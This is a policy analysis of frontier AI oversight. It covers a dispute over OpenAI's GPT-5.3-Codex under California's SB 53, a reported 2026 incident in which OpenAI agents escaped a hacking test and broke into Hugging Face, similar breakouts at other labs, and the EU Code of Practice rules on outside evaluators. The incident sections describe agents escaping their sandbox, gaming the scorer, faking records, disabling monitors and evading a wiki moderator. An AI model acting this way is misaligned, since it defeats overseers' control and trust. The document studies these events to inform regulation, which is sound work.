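OpenAI was less cautious about long-range autonomy. It wrote that it lacked robust evaluations for this capability and had to rely on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. It had no evidence that the model had the necessary autonomy and proceeded as if it did not, whereas uncertainty about cyber capability had led OpenAI to assume that ability was present. Assuming the model lacked the necessary autonomy meant that OpenAI did not need a safeguard it had not finished building.

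Other parts of the card weaken that assumption. Discussing the simulated attacks, OpenAI wrote that the model's steady progress through multi-step operations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of analysis. Neither observation proves that the model could carry out a serious attack alone, which the framework's definition requires, but both are reasons to test whether it could.

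OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but asynchronously, meaning that the monitor reviewed the model's actions after they happened. The company acknowledged that this could not prevent harm in the way an adequate misalignment safeguards report would require, though it thought the monitoring gave some sign that the model had a low propensity for misalignment. In a note at the end of the same passage, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for High models that also had long-range autonomy, and that future versions would make this clearer.

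### The accusation and the reply

The Midas Project argued that the High rating had triggered the misalignment safeguards, that OpenAI had released the model without them, and that it had therefore violated SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the accusation on February 10, five days after the release. As a fallback, the group argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release.

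OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had gone through the full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy. OpenAI based its conclusion about autonomy on the proxy evaluations and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that two other outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, agreed with Calvin.

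The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public. The state sued OpenAI in November, but that case centers on the company's agents breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The suit also relies on older laws, and the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation and court orders to stop the alleged practices. SB 53's penalty section allows larger fines but does not provide for such orders.

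The February argument came up again after the break-in. The models involved had reportedly operated independently for days, and *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the founder of the Midas Project asked where the safeguards were now. His question was fair, but these were later, more capable models, so their behavior cannot show whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February.

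OpenAI has since moved closer to its critics' view. In *Path to Astra*, it concluded that its Astra model was Critical in cybersecurity and wrote that safeguards for such a model must cover the model's own misaligned actions as well as malicious users, both during development and before release. This doesn't concede the earlier point, which concerned a level below Critical.

### What the documents could and could not settle

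Publication made the accusation possible. An outside group with no special access could compare the framework with the system card and find a mismatch in less than a week, partly because OpenAI had disclosed awkward facts, including the limits of its monitoring and its lack of a good autonomy test. OpenAI had published frameworks and system cards before any law required it to, so SB 53 was not the reason these documents existed. But because of the law, OpenAI was accused of a legal violation and not just of breaking a voluntary promise.

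After that, the documents ran out. Three questions remained open, and each needs a different remedy.

| Question | What OpenAI published | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the framework require misalignment safeguards? | The original wording and a later note on its intended meaning | A decision by a court or regulator |
| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | Reliance on proxy tests and expert judgment | Independent tests on long, unassisted tasks |
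| How well did the internal safeguards work? | A brief description of its monitoring | Access to the logs and attempts to evade the monitor |

Testing would not have answered the question about wording. An auditor given the model, the logs and the framework on February 4 would still have had to interpret the same two tables, and might well have accepted the company's account of what it had meant. Gallagher similarly argues that auditing accomplishes little if the standard is hollow, and notes that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a model is released. A lawsuit could produce an authoritative reading, but probably long after the model had been replaced.

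OpenAI had involved several outside organizations, so the card easily satisfies the duty to disclose third-party participation. Irregular tested the model's cyber skills. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, found strong sabotage abilities in a simple simulated setting and low but nonzero rates of covert deception. The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards against misuse and found a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. However, the card does not describe any outside test of the two subjects in dispute, which were long-range autonomy as the framework defines it and the monitoring of internal use. A reader who learned only that four outside organizations had taken part might have assumed that these subjects had been tested too.

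Specific promises are easier to check. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying a model if it lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a coding model, but the result was clearly above it.

The Midas Project made a second accusation against OpenAI in September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments for its Astra models, including for loss of control, and had not done so. This accusation was also of the simpler kind, because outsiders don't need access to the model to check whether a promised document is public, although the parties may still disagree about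 what counts as an assessment.

### The case for disclosure first

People who favor starting with disclosure rules can accept most of this and still defend the law. They argue that legislators do not yet know which technical rules to write. Anthropic made this argument in July 2025 in its proposal *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. Anthropic wanted the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, with legal penalties for lying about compliance. It warned against rigid government standards because evaluation methods can become outdated within months.

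OpenAI has changed its cyber tests repeatedly. It introduced simulated network attacks in April 2025, replaced its set of hacking puzzles in July, and added new attack scenarios in August, in November and again for GPT-5.3-Codex. If California had written the April tests into law, developers would have spent the following year having to pass outdated tests. Under a disclosure law, each change appears in the next system card, where outside experts can criticize it.

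There is also a political argument that a modest law in force produces more information than an ambitious one that the governor vetoes. In his message vetoing SB 1047, quoted by the California State Assembly, Governor Gavin Newsom objected to a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He then convened the experts who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and SB 53 draws on their principles. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) describe SB 53 as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes a similar case.

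The expert report prioritized public-facing transparency but also called third-party risk assessments "essential", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The legislature made transparency mandatory but did not require third-party assessments, only disclosure of any that had taken place.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, in their November 2026 report for Carnegie, base the "trust" in "trust but verify" on the fact that companies hold much of the technical expertise. They also say California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. Several contributors and advisers have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services. These moves are a reason to examine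 the advice closely, but they also mean that someone who helped write it now works at the agency that receives incident reports.

More evidence will come from other states. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. With three states collecting similar information, officials could compare how a developer describes the same incident to each. Differences in the laws' wording may limit these comparisons. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with international rules, finds that governments still disagree on key definitions and scope.

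The February dispute gives fairly good support to the argument that disclosure should come first because it helps lawmakers learn. The dispute exposed an unclear trigger for safeguards and the lack of a robust test for autonomy, and a legislature could act on either. It gives weaker support to the argument that disclosure provides accountability. The "trust" half of the approach was working by February 5, when the documents came out, but the "verify" half depended on an attorney general who may or may not have been investigating and an emergency agency that could not demand a test.

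The law may also encourage vaguer promises, because the attorney general can enforce every precise commitment in a binding framework. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the legal version as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped the policy's core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher works for a group that campaigns against such changes, and Anthropic might reasonably answer that a company should not turn experimental commitments into legal liabilities. But if other developers do the same, the binding documents will contain fewer and fewer commitments that anyone can check against the developers'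 conduct. Minimum content rules would help, but would reduce the flexibility that disclosure-first advocates value.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes OpenAI's request that the law "be amended to expand safeguards". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

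The request came a month after the Hugging Face break-in, which SB 53 did not cover (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Six months of argument over published documents had not led to one. Supporters of disclosure first could still count the request as a success, since a company that had opposed the law was now proposing specific ways to extend it.

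Self-interest may have played a part. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could become a "moat" for established developers, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. He added that the protections might be necessary anyway. OpenAI had warned Newsom in 2025 that early-stage companies often cannot absorb compliance costs. Small companies would be exempt if the legislature limited the new duties to large developers using SB 53's revenue threshold.

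A monitoring duty would regulate conduct directly, whereas SB 53 mostly leaves conduct to each company's framework. In February, OpenAI was monitoring its internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex with a system that reviewed actions only after the model had taken them. That system might satisfy a law that simply required "monitoring", even though OpenAI had acknowledged that the system could not prevent harm. Legislators would have to specify whether the monitor must be able to stop a model, how quickly, and who outside the company may try to get past it.

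## The Hugging Face break-in: what incident reporting revealed and what investigation added

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. The models were working as agents, using software tools and carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. They escaped their test environment through a flaw in software that OpenAI hosted internally, then entered Hugging Face's servers using leaked credentials and further vulnerabilities. Within six weeks, Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators had all published accounts of the incident.

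### How the break-in became known

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, was the first of these. The company had detected an intrusion earlier that week, concluded that an autonomous AI system was responsible and reported it to law enforcement. It did not know which model the attacker had used.

OpenAI did not know who the attackers were either. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, its staff contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a different attack, by agents on its own research systems. While investigating that attack, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They compared findings with Hugging Face on July 20 and realized that OpenAI's agents were probably the attackers. OpenAI announced this the next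 day.

In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". But the alert came six days after the break-in ended and three days after Hugging Face's post. Reuters reported the delay on July 24, citing unnamed sources. State attorneys general referred to the Reuters article in an August 4 letter to OpenAI, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published. OpenAI published its full timeline three weeks later.

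The August report also revealed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal software. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, a day before agents found another way out. It now acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

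### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. They published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. The table compares OpenAI's first announcement with their report.

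| | OpenAI, July 21 | METR and Redwood, August 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | "A combination of OpenAI models" | About 700 agents, from a group of roughly 1,200 |
| Coordination | Not mentioned | More than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board |
| Motive | To steal the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |
| Concealment | Not mentioned | Faked records of some actions in about 7% of the transcripts examined |

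OpenAI had disclosed the message board in a conference talk on August 5, but outsiders had little idea how many agents were involved. The attorneys general had written about "OpenAI's agent" in the singular, and the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted the new figure with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible.

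The investigation found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the test's automated scorer, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Many of the test's tasks (30–40%, according to its creators) were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task without solving it, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed the temptation, though a developer that relied on the July announcement might have concluded that it would.

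The investigators also found that the group did things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others agreed to risk failing their own tasks to run experiments for the rest. A developer that tests agents only one at a time could therefore report its results honestly and still miss what a thousand of them might do together.

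The investigators needed far more than a published report to learn all this. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, along with the contents of the message board, conversations with nine researchers and roughly $400,000 in computing credits. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but returned twice, for a total of six days. Wijk and colleagues write that the extra visits led them to expand and revise the report significantly.

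Their access had limits. OpenAI set the period under review, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the damage went or how well OpenAI had responded. The investigation therefore did not examine the June 27 decision to let the test continue, and the public account of that decision comes from OpenAI. The company could also remove non-public information, although the investigators say they flagged any redaction important to their conclusions. The transcripts were far too long to read, so the investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

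Critics thought the terms were too narrow. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who argued that OpenAI's conditions made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told her that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for future access. METR took no payment, and its findings were unflattering to OpenAI, but the dependence Krueger describes could affect which questions are asked as much as how they are answered.

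### Whether any law required a report

OpenAI did not mention a legal duty to disclose in its July announcement, and it is unclear whether one applied. California's SB 53 mostly covers incidents that cause actual harm, such as death or injury, and nobody has reported such harm from the break-in.

The exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls comes closer to applying. The agents got past OpenAI's controls and falsified some records, in a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the exception applies and whether the episode materially raised catastrophic risk. The evidence about deception came from an investigation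 that ended weeks after any reporting deadline would have passed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events.

The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But the AI Act's reporting duty applies only once a model is on the market, and about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The argument that OpenAI had to report the attack therefore depends mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. Agents running on Sol copied some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI could reply that those agents used a test configuration without the safeguards customers get.

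According to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo), European Commission officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before going public. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

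Both accounts could be true if OpenAI told the Commission but not Parliament. The warning must have come shortly before publication, because OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on July 20 and published on July 21. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", which suggests the first contact was informal. The Commission's power to compel answers began on August 2, and it sent its first information requests after that.

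### How other incidents came out

In late May, OpenAI agents had already taken over DseWiki, a largely dormant German website for programmers, and begun using it to swap advice on cheating at tasks and avoiding detection. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, a volunteer moderator noticed on June 2 and began deleting their pages as spam. The agents later made backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ", because the moderator was working through the site alphabetically.

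The public learned of this only on September 4, when Seetharaman and Satter reported it in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Independent researchers had found more than 15,000 edits while searching the internet for signs of unauthorized AI agents. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Others said that legal advisers had resisted a wider investigation, which OpenAI denied.

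After confirming the incident, OpenAI called it a case of misalignment similar to ones it had already disclosed, and said the industry had no standard for reporting such events. This position has some support. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, and The Next Web points out that the EU rules set no obvious deadline for reporting a model that merely behaves in unintended ways. OpenAI still filed an incident report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report.

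After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, according to Freedman and Hadfield (2026) in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. A contractor had mistakenly given the models' test environment internet access. The models took data in one break-in and left malware in another. Anthropic disclosed this on July 30 and had added a fourth case by September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. These incidents led it to raise its rating of misalignment risk.

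| Incident | Who noticed first | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | Posts by Hugging Face and then OpenAI |
| German wiki, May to July | A volunteer moderator | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Anthropic's first three cases | Anthropic, months later | Anthropic's own announcement |

Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins during tests after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed theirs. CNN covered Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express covered Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

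There are probably more incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented dozens of other cases of agent misbehavior across all the major AI companies. Most were presumably much less serious than a break-in.

### Reaching what developers miss

A duty to report works only if the developer notices an incident and decides that it fits the legal definition. Anthropic could not have reported its first three cases on time under any law, because it did not know about them. OpenAI knew about the wiki but did not think it had to announce it.

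Broader reporting triggers would help with incidents like the wiki. Johnston wants existing laws expanded so that the public hears about the next such case, whichever company it comes from. Legislators would also need to shorten the deadlines. If California had required a report once OpenAI found, on July 5, that agents had taken control of internal software, the state's usual 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 20, a week after the break-in ended. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 8, the day agents got back onto the internet. But with broader triggers, a regulator that receives hundreds of reports of harmless cheating may overlook the serious one.

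Monitoring duties are meant to catch incidents that nobody at the company has noticed. A Commission official said in July that the recent cases showed the importance of monitoring by developers, and OpenAI asked California in August to require it during training and evaluation. But OpenAI's monitoring tool did raise an alert on June 27, and people failed to respond properly to it. A monitoring law would therefore also have to specify who must hear about an alert and when a test has to stop.

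Whistleblowers can challenge a company's decision to stay quiet, as the people who spoke to Reuters about the wiki did. The EU now has a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI developers, whereas SB 53 protects only employees with certain safety responsibilities. Neither measure would have exposed Anthropic's incidents while nobody inside the company knew of them.

METR proposes that companies log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. An inspector could then check the log, including cases the company had decided were too minor to report. Freedman and Hadfield would go further and have licensed outside organizations verify whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. Freedman heads an organization that promotes this model, but their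 complaint that the public knows about the July failures only because the companies chose to disclose them is hard to dismiss. Hugging Face would probably have traced its attackers eventually, since OpenAI's systems had appeared in its investigation, but no outsider was in a similar position to expose Anthropic's failures.

### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, began investigating OpenAI after the break-in and sued it on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance and that its safety promises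 are deceptive. He is seeking penalties and court orders, and wants the company to give up any profits from those practices (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. He cites its report from early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites its research report from a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

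OpenAI can reasonably complain that if it had published less, Bonta would have had less to quote. Lawyers at other developers may well conclude that publishing less is safer, especially when no law requires them to report an incident.

Bonta also alleges that the full extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". If the case goes forward, the state can use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records and answer questions under oath. It could ask who decided on June 27 to let the test continue, and what they knew at the time.

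## The EU Code of Practice: documentation combined with outside evaluators

California may have to sue to see OpenAI's internal records. In the European Union, developers that sign the Code of Practice promise to send the AI Office a detailed report on each new systemic-risk model and, in most cases, to let independent outside evaluators test the model before release. The Code gives developers two ways to release a model without this outside testing.

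### What the AI Act itself requires

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model and mostly concerns documents. The European Commission's current text requires technical documentation, information for businesses, a public summary of training content and a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of free, open-source models can skip the first two, unless the model is a systemic-risk model.

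Two annexes, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, set the minimum contents. Annex XI covers the documentation for the AI Office. Every developer must describe the model's architecture, training, data sources, main design choices and the reasons for them, and the computing power and energy used in training. For a systemic-risk model, the developer must also include its evaluation strategy and results and describe any adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Annex XII covers the information for businesses and does not include evaluation results. A hospital building an assistant on the model would learn the maximum input length but might never see the evaluation results that the AI Office can request.

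A developer could comply with Article 53 by accurately documenting a model it had barely tested. For models with systemic risk, Article 55, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. But the Act does not require external testing. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to "internal or independent external testing".

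CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, notes that the Act is vague about how to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Code fills in the details. Its Transparency chapter covers Annex XII and the part of Annex XI that applies to all developers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), businesses should receive the documentation within 14 days of asking, and developers must keep it for ten years. A second chapter covers copyright. The Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rule on outside evaluators, applies only to systemic-risk models.

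### The framework and the decision to release

The Safety and Security chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025, requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior. For each risk, the developer's safety framework must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would require.

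The developer may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin for weak tests and safeguards that might fail. Requiring measurable tiers should reduce the vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found in companies' frameworks, but developers still choose where the tiers begin and how much risk to accept. Martino Lena objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that the AI Office enforces rules whose key terms depend partly on the developers' own criteria.

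Developers must finalize the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it. At least once a year, they must check whether they have followed it and record any departures and the reasons for them. This might expose some broken promises, but it would probably not have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI believed it had complied and would have had no departure to record.

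The Code also asks developers to make specific people responsible for managing risk. One way to comply is to put an executive who does not also run research or product development in charge of monitoring systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for dividing these responsibilities.

### What the Model Report contains and when it arrives

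In the Model Report, the developer must explain how it decided to release the model, in addition to providing the justification, test results and sample outputs described earlier. It must compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to the risks of the fully elicited model. It must also describe each safeguard's limitations and how it expects to develop the model over the next six months, and attach any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

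The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so a developer could send it on the morning of the release. The Code does not set aside time for the AI Office to review it before then. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late. The developer must still send an interim version with its justification for releasing the model and any major changes to the wider risk landscape. The AI Office might therefore receive the full test results three weeks after the release.

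Developers must update the report when they have reason to believe something has materially undermined the justification, such as new tools, a serious incident or a better way of testing. If they change the model deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. A jump as large as the one in Google's upgrade of Deep Think would probably trigger this duty. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model is due within a month.

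The Code entitles the public to a summary at most, and developers can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

### Incidents and records

Signatories must send the AI Office an initial incident report within a deadline that depends on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
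| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

These deadlines run from the day the developer learns of its model's involvement. If the five-day deadline had applied to the Hugging Face break-in, it would have run from July 20, when OpenAI discovered its model's involvement, to July 25.

The initial report covers the basic facts, and the analysis of causes can come later. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A near miss does not require its own report, but it can be a reason to update the framework or the Model Report.

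Signatories keep incident records for at least five years and documentation on the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten. They must also be able to show the AI Office the "key decisions" in their risk management. These might include a decision like OpenAI's on June 27 to let its hacking test continue.

### Who signed, and what follows for those who did not

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, Euronews reported (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

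Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must show compliance by other adequate means, such as a "gap analysis" that compares their measures with the Code's. They may also get more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to test models and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

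Meta has therefore avoided the Code's rule on outside evaluators but may have made testing by the AI Office more likely. Signatories can also leave the Code at any time.

### The rule on outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter requires qualified, independent outside evaluators to assess the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, and good information security. They must not depend on the developer financially or operationally, and must be free to reach their own conclusions. The Code does not specify when a fee becomes financial dependence, which matters because some developers pay their outside testers. The AI Office has held a workshop on these questions, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose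 AI models* presents the results.

Appendix 3.4 sets out what the evaluators should receive:

- adequate access to the model, which may include its internal activations, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards
- information such as the system prompt (the standing instructions the model gets before a user writes anything), relevant training data and earlier test results
- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as an example that suits most tests
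- enough computing power, staff and engineering support

Much of this depends on what "adequate" and "as appropriate" mean. The Code is stricter about interference, and prohibits developers from storing or analyzing the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation for a risk in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the Code calls a safe reference model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and have no known differences that could materially raise the risk. A model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the Code came out, or if its developer has fully assessed it, found the risks acceptable and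 sent the AI Office a Model Report. In both cases, the developer must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

The other exemption applies if the developer searches early and still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of a suitable search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer can then release the model, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer must justify using either exemption in the Model Report.

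After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. But a model that counts as similarly safe is exempt from outside testing both before and after release, and its developer need not publish a summary of its Model Report.

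### One release, four risks

Suppose a company has sold Model A since May 2025 and plans to release Model B in March 2027. B is cheaper than A and can work for days as an agent. No outsider has tested A for the four risks, but A can be the reference model because it was on sale before the Code was published. The company runs a lightweight benchmark for each risk, scored out of 100, with higher scores for more dangerous models.

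| Risk | Model A | Model B | Outside test of B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 41 | 40 | No: similarly safe |
| Manipulation | 55 | 55 | No: similarly safe |
| Cyberattacks | 38 | 62 | Yes: a security firm tests it |
| Loss of control | 47 | 46 | No: the company finds no qualified evaluator |

B scores slightly lower than A on loss of control, but it does not qualify as similarly safe because it can work alone for days, a known difference that could raise the risk. The company opens a public call for outside evaluators and keeps it open for 20 business days. One research group applies, but its information security is too weak. The company explains this in the Model Report, widens its safety margin and releases B with outside testing of only one of the four risks, hacking. Outsiders tested that risk only because B is better at hacking than A.

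The weapons result could also be wrong. A and B might do equally well on a lightweight benchmark of multiple-choice questions even though B is much better at helping an amateur through weeks of failed experiments. The company would lose the exemption if it knew about this difference, but the test most likely to reveal it is missing.

B could then become the reference for Model C. If C scores one point higher, the company might call the increase negligible and compare Model D with C. After ten such releases, the latest model would be ten points above A. The Code's text does not clearly rule this out, but signatories agree to interpret every rule in light of its purpose, and the AI Office could ask for a direct comparison with A.

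Even so, the similar-model exemption is sensible in principle. Evaluators are scarce, and repeating the same chemistry tests on every cheaper variant would waste their time. The exemption is of little use for a model that sets new records, because its scores will usually be too high to qualify. Such a model's developer is more likely to need the exemption for developers who search for evaluators and find none.

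### How the rule developed, and why companies objected

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, called for independent experts to test systemic-risk models before release. In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for these models. One was outside assessment, with an exception for models that were already sufficiently safe. The draft no longer included key performance indicators, which would have set measures for judging compliance. The final version of the systemic-risk chapter has ten commitments, and the outside assessment requirement is now in an appendix. It still binds signatories, because they commit to conducting their evaluations as the appendix specifies.

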